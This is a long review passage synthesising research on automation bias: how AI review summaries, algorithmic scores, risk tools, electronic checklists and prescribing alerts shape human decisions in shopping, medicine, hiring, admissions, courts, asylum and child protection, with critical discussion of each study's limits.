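*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries of guest reviews raised purchase rates and led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. This may help users if the summaries are accurate, since comparing ten hotels could be more useful than reading thirty reviews of one. The experiment measured browsing and sales, so it can't show whether travellers ended up in better hotels.

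The accuracy of AI summaries is in doubt on at least one site, TripAdvisor. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the site's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. They scored each text from −1 to 1 with VADER, a program that rates tone from positive and negative words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for low-rated hotels, at up to 0.45, and for hotels with few reviews, where travellers have the least other information.

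The comparison probably overstates the distortion. If 90 guests write reviews that score 0.9 and ten write reviews that score −0.9, the average is 0.72, close to the real figure, but an accurate summary would still be mostly praise and score far higher. Scores also can't exceed 1, so a hotel whose reviews already score 0.9 has little room for inflation, which must explain part of the larger gap for poor hotels. But whatever the cause, a summary that scores nearly the same for a mediocre hotel as for an excellent one is less help in choosing between them.

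Alessa and colleagues found a change in a different direction, with review summaries more often toning down praise. They summarised one review at a time with general-purpose models, whereas a travel site summarises many reviews at once with a system it designed for the task. Design choices can favour some sellers even if nobody intends it. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a preliminary draft by Zhai and Ching (2026), describes how Amazon's system first extracts the themes that reviews mention most, then judges the tone of only the reviews that mention those themes.

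Suppose a headset has ten reviews, four of them fake. All four fake reviews praise its comfort and sound, because people who haven't used a product tend to write about generic merits. The six genuine reviews each describe something different, such as a cracked hinge or a dropped connection. The summary therefore focuses on comfort and sound and omits the hinge, even though most of the reviews are genuine.

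Zhai and Ching report that products likely to have fake reviews received more positive summaries than others with similar average ratings. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales rank of those products improved by about 20% on average, while that of products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, worsened by about 10%. The researchers used a credibility-grading service to infer which products had fake reviews. Sellers who buy reviews may also have changed their tactics in the same period, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference.

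### Patient records and asylum interviews

Doctors and officials usually know much more about their cases than shoppers do, and they can open the full file. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 comments, mostly positive, on AI summaries of patients' records. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. A physician has to know the record to notice that something is missing, so the comments probably undercount omissions. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate", a one-word change that could lead to the wrong treatment.

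People also make mistakes when they summarise. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, clinicians rated the AI's summary higher than a clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. They found 11 pieces of wrong information in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by clinicians. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries that the much older GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote of 100 visits. It found that they invented some information and left some out, though the average error had little potential to cause harm.

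A summary can also affect which parts of the record a clinician examines. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals who worked on reducing patients' cardiac risk used AI summaries as a starting point for exploring the data. One was glad not to have to make "a summary in my head". If the summary leaves out a week of high blood pressure, a clinician who starts from it may have less reason to look at that week.

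Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested an AI tool that summarises interview transcripts. In pilots between May and December 2024, it saved decision-makers about 23 minutes per case. Specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even after this check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

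The Home Office found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. But the pilots were small, and decision-makers never saw the worst 9% of summaries, so the pilots could not have shown what happens when an official relies on one. Without checks, those summaries would be used in 90 of every thousand cases.

By June 2026 the tool was in use on real claims, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing led by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. It runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament that officials can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. The 23 minutes saved are hard to reconcile with that requirement. Some of the saving may come from finding passages faster, but a summary can't save officials much reading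 if they still read every page.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to counter the emphasis on early text is to summarise each part separately. Alessa and colleagues split a review into three, gave each part a third of the summary's length and joined the results. With Llama 3 8B, the average similarity between summary and source rose from 0.843 to 0.910, so the summaries covered more of the text. But the share of summaries counted as favouring the start also rose, from 7.0% to 15.1%. Each third had equal room in the summary, so the measure probably reflects something else, such as reviewers naming the product and their main opinion at the start. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to fix position bias by summarising in stages had mixed success.

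None of the 18 methods the researchers tried worked for every model and task. When they instructed Llama 3 8B not to omit anything or alter the tone, it changed the tone of reviews slightly more often than without the instruction (15.2% against 14.5%). Making it less likely to choose negative words reduced tone changes to 13.6%, but it raised the share of summaries favouring the start of the text to 18.4% and could also mute fair criticism.

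A second model could check the summaries, but current AI judges are worst at detecting omissions, the main way summaries fail. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI judge on accurate clinical notes and altered copies of them, using a score where 0.5 is guessing. The judges scored 0.79–0.94 when a note contained added or changed content, but only 0.50–0.63 when something was missing. *COVERAGE-TRACE* proposes looking for omissions by altering a fact in the source. If Asha's letter is changed to say the writer would not rehire her, and the model finds the same summary just as likely as before, the summary probably never reflected that fact.

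Links to the source make a summary easier to check. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that fills in a fixed list of what a doctor needs to know about a patient with heart failure and links key details to the original documents. In a pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed records faster without becoming less accurate. The fixed list may matter more than the links, because an empty entry shows a doctor that something is missing, while a link can only lead to facts the summary already mentions. The asylum summaries had no source references.

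Showing the original text next to the summary helps if people read the original. In the Amazon experiment by Wang and colleagues, where participants had to read both, the customer reviews outweighed an AI summary that contradicted them. On the mock search pages, the one-sided summaries shifted opinions even though all twelve results stayed in view. On Trip.com, customers who had a summary read fewer of the reviews.

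## Scores and recommendations shown beside each case

A manager who reads each applicant's full file alongside the AI's score has the information she needs to disagree with the score. Whether she does seems to depend heavily on the setting. In one large experiment, people choosing job applicants online followed a biased AI almost exactly. In another, officers at a selective US university admitted an applicant about equally often whether they saw the higher or the lower of two scores.

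### Five résumés in four minutes

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to read five men's résumés in four minutes and pick three to interview for a job. Two applicants were White and two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and the student or heritage societies on their résumés signalled their group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth had experience suited to a different job, and the AI never recommended him.

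Each person did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations in random order. The neutral set recommended one applicant from each group. The moderate set favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had when the researchers used them to screen résumés. The severe set recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

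Each person picked three applicants, who can't be split evenly between two groups, so the researchers measured how often most of a person's picks were White. For well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner, this happened 49% of the time both without AI and with neutral recommendations. It rose to 75% when the AI leaned moderately towards White applicants, favouring them in 74% of its recommendations, and to 90% when it recommended only White applicants. When the AI favoured the other group to the same degrees, the figure fell to 25% and 9%. For low-paid jobs, such as usher, people's choices also moved strongly with the recommendations.

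The 90% is the share of selections with a White majority, not the share of chosen applicants who were White. A White majority meant two White applicants and one other, so each White applicant had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. Without AI, all four had about 75%. That is still a large effect for a recommendation that carried no information about who was better.

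However, the task made the AI easy to follow. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so anyone who took the AI's two names and added another automatically reproduced its bias without any loss of quality. The experiment mostly shows how people choose between equally good applicants. In 15% of the rounds, people chose the unqualified fifth applicant, which suggests that many were skimming. The researchers excluded those rounds.

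Thinking poorly of the AI did little to protect people from its influence. When it recommended only non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, people who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than without AI. People who said the recommendations were unimportant shifted by only 4 points when the severe recommendations matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when they contradicted them. Like the shoppers who misjudged the influence of Amazon's summaries, these people misjudged how much the AI had influenced them.

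### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues trained two models to predict university admission from past decisions, one using the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other using that cycle and the one before. This let them vary the score that admissions officers saw without showing scores known to be worse, which would have been unethical. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but their scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 regular round. The researchers chose at random which score the officers saw.

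For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the draw therefore determined whether officers saw the higher, more favourable score or the lower one. Officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33) could easily be due to chance.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, which rules out anything like the deference in the résumé experiment. The effect could still be large enough to matter to an applicant, because an extra 1.1 points would raise a 4.0% chance of getting in by about a quarter.

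Larger gaps between the two models' scores did not produce larger effects, though they should have if the officers had relied on the scores. For gaps of four to six points, the reported effects average 1.8 points more admissions with the higher score, but including gaps of three points brings the average to almost zero. Among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect of the higher score was slightly negative.

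Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Their data can't show which. They also infer that the scores were meaningful inputs because admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. That rise is weak evidence of influence. Both models learned to predict the university's own decisions, so their scores would have tracked admissions even if no officer had looked at them. Every application also came with a score, so the trial can't show what changed when the university introduced scoring.

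### What separates the two settings

| | Résumé experiment | Admissions trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | People recruited online | Experienced admissions officers |
| Time | Four minutes for five résumés | Ordinary review, with a heavy caseload |
| Other evidence | A short work history, a name and club memberships | Grades, essays, recommendation letters and school background |
| Stakes | Invented applicants | Real places at a university |
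| Change in the AI's output | From no recommendation to backing only one racial group | About two points out of ten, on average, where the models disagreed |
| What the output told people | Whom to choose | Roughly whom to read first, with no cut-off |

An AI's view affects a decision most when the other evidence is balanced. If a push from the AI replaces the push from position in the formula for position bias in language models, the chance of a favourable decision is $1/(1 + e^{-(v + a)})$, where $v$ is how strongly the other evidence favours the applicant and $a$ is the push from the AI. If the evidence is balanced ($v = 0$), a push of 1 raises the chance from 50% to 73%. If the evidence is clearly unfavourable ($v = -3$), the same push raises it from 5% to 12%. The résumé experiment was designed to keep $v$ near zero, but $v$ is well below zero for most applicants to a selective university.

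This explains only part of the difference between the results. On the formula's scale, the severe recommendations for well-paid jobs pushed decisions by about 2.3. The push in the admissions trial was about 0.1, with a confidence interval reaching 0.25. These figures are rough, and the admissions average combines applications too weak for any score to help with close calls where the push may have been stronger.

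The size of the change in the AI's output explains some of the rest. If the effect grew in proportion to the gap between scores, moving an applicant from 1 to 10 would have an effect of about 0.5, still much less than 2.3. The remaining difference could come from expertise, time, stakes or the way the AI presented its view. The two experiments differ in all of these, so they can't show which matters most. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed how people responded to the AI, but they measured experience with a single question on a three-point scale. Studies of doctors give a better test of expertise.

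### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

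A later simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists. They read 15 invented case reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. The test had two versions, with misleading estimates on different cases, so the same cases appeared with both good and bad estimates.

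| Study | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 trainees in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 trainees in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

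Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in both studies, but by very different amounts. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience still lost more than a third of their accuracy in the mammogram study. The senior trainees in the other study lost almost none. They also distrusted the bad estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior trainees.

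The senior trainees may have been resilient because the cases were invented. ChatGPT wrote them as text, and two radiologists edited them until the findings fitted the intended diagnosis. Someone with textbook knowledge could therefore see that an estimate was wrong, whereas a real mammogram can be ambiguous even to an expert. The senior trainees were also a different group, so their resilience may have come from something other than training.

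None of these figures compares readings with AI to readings without it. The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones. For example, a radiologist who would classify 60% of mammograms correctly alone might reach 80% with good suggestions and fall to 20% with bad ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, did include unaided readings. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI pointed to an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

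Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the mammogram figures to clinics, because the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in use, and no patient was at risk. With an AI that was wrong in only 5% of cases, a 60-point fall in accuracy in those cases would lower overall accuracy by 3 points, and correct suggestions might more than make up for it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and the damage was similar. The problem seems to be deference to advice in general at least as much as deference to machines.

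So expertise alone doesn't explain why the admissions officers ignored the difference between scores. The radiologists received a proposed answer to the question they had to decide, while the officers received a rough forecast to consider alongside essays and letters. The form of the AI's output is therefore a plausible explanation, though none of these experiments varied it alone.

### Following the AI more for some applicants than others

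Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for following an AI's recommendations when they fit one's prejudices and rejecting the others. A reviewer who does this could make the result worse than either she or the AI would alone, whereas an even-handed reviewer who follows half the recommendations would reduce the AI's bias.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, studied algorithmic scores in hiring. They showed 260 German-speaking participants eight applicants for each of two jobs. Each applicant had a photo, a name, qualifications and a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm, that participants could adjust. Half the participants saw fair scores, while the other half saw scores about ten points lower for applicants with Turkish names than for equally qualified applicants with German names.

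Participants changed the biased scores more than the fair ones, and on average their changes favoured the Turkish applicants. Those who saw the biased scores narrowed the gap between a Turkish applicant and his equally qualified German counterpart by about four points more than those who saw the fair scores did, which left more than half of the ten-point penalty in place.

Only 54 of the 130 people who saw the biased algorithm said afterwards that it had favoured German applicants, compared with 15 of the 130 who saw the fair one. People who noticed the bias did not change the scores detectably more or less than those who didn't, but they were more often dissatisfied with the algorithm's final choice. Some participants apparently raised a score that looked too low without connecting it to the applicant's background. These corrections are useful, but they wouldn't prompt anyone to report the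 system.

The evidence of selective adherence was weak. Of six correlations between attitudes to Turkish people and changes to the scores, only one was statistically significant. It was small ($r = -0.156$) and, with six tests, could plausibly be chance. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite an earlier study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc with a clearer result. Participants in that study didn't follow the algorithm by default, but they were more likely to follow its negative ratings of people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Most participants in the hiring experiment had no experience in human resources, so its results are weak evidence of how recruiters would behave.

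### Judges with risk scores

Courts provide evidence on professionals making real decisions. A reform in Kentucky gave judges a default bail recommendation based on each defendant's risk score, which they could override. Lee and colleagues report Alex Albright's finding that judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. This resembles selective adherence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note another cause in Albright's results. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, so the racial gap could have widened even if each judge had treated Black and white defendants alike.

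In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores for sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. According to Lee and colleagues, the reform did not bring the public safety gains its designers expected. Leniency toward the young may have been a deliberate choice rather than an error, since a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust.

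Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a judge at first bail hearings received three risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). A fixed formula combined the scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the area would tolerate, and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

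Providing this information had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. But the trial involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, so it can't show how judges in general respond. The algorithm also didn't decide any cases by itself, so researchers can only estimate how it would have done alone.

### Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

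The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop is that the person will correct the AI's mistakes. A software fault in Allegheny County's child-protection service let researchers test this on real cases. The county's screening tool scores each call from 1 to 20 and labels the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation. Workers need a supervisor's approval to overrule that label. After the tool launched in August 2016, a fault made it read some family records as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been.

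When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the true score was higher, compared with about 30% of other calls. These decisions were mostly good by the county's own standard. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low, and to 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They chose an investigation for 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and for 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the mislabelled families might have been investigated anyway, because even a corrected score could be fairly high.

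A worker could make these corrections without noticing that the tool was broken. She had the details of the call, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the family's records, which were correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and they ask whether staff who start with a score on the screen would do as well. The study can't show whether they would, and the question matters more as a tool ages and experienced staff leave.

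In a separate study of the same service, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that workers reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. According to Lee and colleagues, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward was 9% after the workers' judgement, compared with 20% under the algorithm alone. Albright found the opposite among judges in Kentucky, whose discretion added to the algorithm's disparities. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the decisions are more accurate.

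The strongest evidence that human review can improve results comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Grimon and Mills studied 4,681 children reported to the child-protection service. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score predicting whether the service would remove the child from home within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

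Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.046$). The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in good health, but they investigated about as many families as before and no more children with high scores.

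The score relied mainly on a family's past contact with the service and ignored the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore get a low score, although state law required an investigation. A child with a long history would probably get a high score, even if the new report described nothing that counted as abuse. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Their simulations suggest that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

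This makes the admissions trial harder to interpret. In Colorado, the score improved decisions by changing what workers discussed, even though they didn't follow it. A researcher who compared only decisions made under slightly higher and slightly lower scores might have found no effect and concluded that the tool didn't matter. The university's scores could also have changed which files officers read closely, and comparing two scores would largely miss that.

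People reviewing an AI's recommendations can fail to correct its errors, and they can also fail to benefit when it is more accurate than they are. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an early and now outdated chatbot model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

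These results fit the idea that reviewers correct an AI when they have relevant information it lacks. The call screeners knew the allegation, and college advisers in a trial at Georgia State University knew their students. Lee and colleagues report that roughly two-thirds of those advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context the algorithm didn't have. The radiologists, however, saw the same image that the AI had supposedly analysed, and the people in the résumé experiment had no further evidence to separate the four good applicants.

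### What bias tests, training and explanations changed

The résumé experiment also tested a remedy that many employers already use in staff training, the implicit association test. The version used here measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Half the participants took it before choosing applicants and half afterwards. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first can make people 13% more likely to choose applicants who don't fit the stereotype for the job.

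For well-paid jobs, people who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants. In comparisons with Asian applicants, the change came in low-paid jobs, where they favoured the Asian applicants less. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. People's test scores didn't predict their choices, so the test may have worked by reminding them of race.

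The 13% is also an average of people's choices over all rounds, including those without AI. The researchers report no significant evidence that the test weakened the link between the AI's recommendations and people's choices. A test that makes people favour a different group on average could offset the bias of an AI that follows the stereotype, but it would add to the bias of an AI that goes against it.

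The evidence for training people in how AI works is even weaker. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half then received language model suggestions that contained serious errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions, so the course didn't fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

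After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. The experiment tested none of these. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias. The Colorado teams had to agree on each case aloud, which may have had a similar effect. The tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, but the county didn't assign workers to teams at random, so something else about the larger teams may have been responsible.

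Explanations have a mixed record. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. They suspect that explanations could have done harm in Allegheny County too. A list of the family's records beside the score might have helped workers spot the false zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records themselves. Sánchez notes that explanations generated after a prediction only approximate how the model reached it, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

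Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly. If Sánchez is right, a hiring manager would get more use from a note that an applicant's licence expires in March, which she can verify in the file, than from a score of 72, which she can check only by assessing the applicant herself.

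## False alerts, missing alerts and electronic checklists

If the software alerts a manager that one applicant in 100 has a licence expiring in March, she will check that licence and probably assume that the other 99 are in order. The absence of an alert gives her no reason to question those files, whereas a score would give her something to question for every applicant.

False and missing alerts in prescribing software can each lead to a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly warns a doctor that a blood thinner her patient needs will react badly with another medicine. If she cancels the prescription without looking up the interaction, she makes a commission error. Now suppose she prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, and no warning appears because the software failed to read the allergy record. If she didn't check because she expected the software to catch allergies, she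 makes an omission error. A pharmacist may be able to review the false warning in a log, but the missing warning leaves no entry to review.

### Engine failure with three kinds of checklist

Much of the early research on these errors comes from aviation. Pilots use checklists in routine flight and in emergencies, and US accident investigators had cited misuse of checklists as a factor in several accidents. An electronic checklist can keep track of skipped items, which should prevent some of these mistakes. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported how crews used such checklists in a simulated engine emergency. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the set-up in more detail.

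Twelve two-pilot crews from one US airline flew a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Four crews used a paper checklist. Another four used a manual electronic version, in which a pilot touched each item on a screen and the software then checked the aircraft. If the pilot touched "flaps 25" and the flaps were in another position, the item turned amber. The last four used an automatic version, which checked about 70% of the items itself as soon as a pilot opened it. It showed completed items in green and left the rest to the pilot.

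After a day of training, each crew flew several short trips. Before the last takeoff, from San Francisco, they heard about birds near the end of the runway. During the climb, a fire warning came on for nine seconds, and another aircraft reported that it had hit birds. Both engines lost power, the right one much more than the left. The crew had to work out what was wrong, decide whether to shut down an engine, and return to land.

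One of the four crews with paper checklists shut down the left engine, which was the better of the two. Five of the eight crews with electronic checklists did the same. All 12 landed safely. The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the aircraft's state. A green checklist item shows that a step is complete, but not whether it was the right step. Mosier and colleagues suggest that relying on a checklist instead of the aircraft's own systems to learn the aircraft's state can discourage crews from gathering information.

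The evidence for this is thin, so the study is more useful for suggesting the hypothesis than for testing it. Six of the 12 crews made the error, and if the type of checklist had no effect, the paper group would include one or none of those six about 27% of the time by chance. Segal notes that the comparison had no rigorous statistical analysis. Some results also favored the automatic checklist. An experienced pilot who observed every flight from the cockpit rated the crews using it highest for communication and decision making (4.3 out of 5, compared with about 3.8 and 3.9 for the others), and those crews finished some routine checks faster.

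### Monitoring with and without an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map.

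Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Everything these students needed to catch its mistakes was on the same screen, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so too much faith in it doesn't seem to explain these errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

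In Skitka and colleagues' study, students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Students with the aid handled about 11 more events correctly among the 88 where it was right, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it was wrong. Skitka and colleagues summarise the result as people without the aid outperforming those with it, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

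On average, each event where the aid was right added about 0.13 correct responses, and each event where it was wrong removed about 0.52. If students had reacted the same way to a less accurate aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on roughly one event in five.

### Prescribing with correct, wrong and no alerts

Skitka's students had no training in flying. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested alerts on 120 students in the last two years of an Australian medical degree, who were much closer to doing the real job. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each patient had a short history and a list of medicines to enter, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

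Each student saw three patients with correct alerts, three with wrong alerts and three with no alerts. Correct alerts warned only about the dangerous medicine. Wrong alerts missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference for every patient. The researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

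| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts cut the total number of errors by 58.8%, and wrong alerts raised it by 86.6%. The total includes mistakes unrelated to the alerts, such as copying a dose incorrectly. The increase per case from wrong alerts was smaller, roughly 70–77%, because the researchers dropped cases in which a planned interruption never happened, and more of these were cases without alerts.

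The first row shows the most important result for omission errors. Lyell and colleagues report that students missed 77.8% of dangerous medicines when the alert failed to appear, compared with 49.1% when they had no alert system. This is an increase of 28.7 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms. Students had the same patient histories and drug reference in both cases, so having alerts apparently made them look less carefully.

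The results have another possible explanation. Whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about another one. Each patient had exactly one dangerous medicine, so a student who had noticed this might assume the false alert had identified it and stop looking. A test with missing alerts but no false ones would measure the effect of missing alerts alone.

Neither complexity nor interruptions had a detectable effect on automation bias, although Lyell and colleagues had expected both to make it worse. Simple cases contained six pieces of information and three medicines, and complex ones contained 17 pieces and eight medicines. Interrupted cases were simple cases in which students had to stop and calculate a dose before they could continue. With wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of simple cases, 79.3% of interrupted cases and 75% of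 complex cases.

This result is only weak reassurance about busy wards. The complex cases may not have been much harder, because students without alerts did about equally badly on simple and complex ones (45.8% and 48.3% missed). Interrupted students could also see their half-finished orders on the screen, which made it easy to resume. The researchers note that more demanding competing tasks might have had a different effect.

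### Why most alerts can be false

In the experiment, every patient had a dangerous prescription. In real use, most prescriptions are safe, and this changes what an alert means. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 (2%) are dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous ones, which is its sensitivity, and stays silent on 90% of the safe ones, which is its specificity. It therefore raises 18 true alerts and misses 2 dangerous prescriptions. It also raises 98 false alerts, which is 10% of the 980 safe prescriptions. The share of alerts that are correct is

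$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = \frac{18}{116} \approx 15.5\%$$

About five alerts in six are false. A doctor who receives ten alerts has a 19% chance that all ten are false. If each alert takes three minutes to check, staff spend almost six hours finding 18 dangerous prescriptions, or 19 minutes for each.

Some real systems are about this accurate. Sánchez describes software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The value of such accuracy depends on how common the problem is. If 20% of the 1,000 prescriptions were dangerous, the prescription software would raise 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts would be correct.

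In this system, the absence of an alert is far more reliable than an alert. Of the 884 prescriptions without an alert, 882 are safe, so a doctor would have to check an average of 442 of them to find each unsafe one. People who learn from experience will therefore come to doubt the alerts and trust their absence. Both habits are reasonable, but people may then ignore some of the 18 true alerts and will miss the two unsafe prescriptions that had no alert.

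Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing many alerts that turn out not to matter. A high override rate can be a sign of it, but the rate is hard to interpret. A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 98 of the 116 alerts, or 84%, and stop every dangerous prescription that the system flagged. A doctor who ignored every alert would override 100% and stop none of those prescriptions.

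It helps to measure overrides of true and false alerts separately. Students in the prescribing experiment overrode 8.3% of the true alerts, often because the patient needed treatment for the condition or already took the medicine. They overrode about 36% of the false ones. At those rates, the doctor above would override about 31% of the 116 alerts. That looks more careful than overriding 84%, but the doctor would cancel 63 safe prescriptions.

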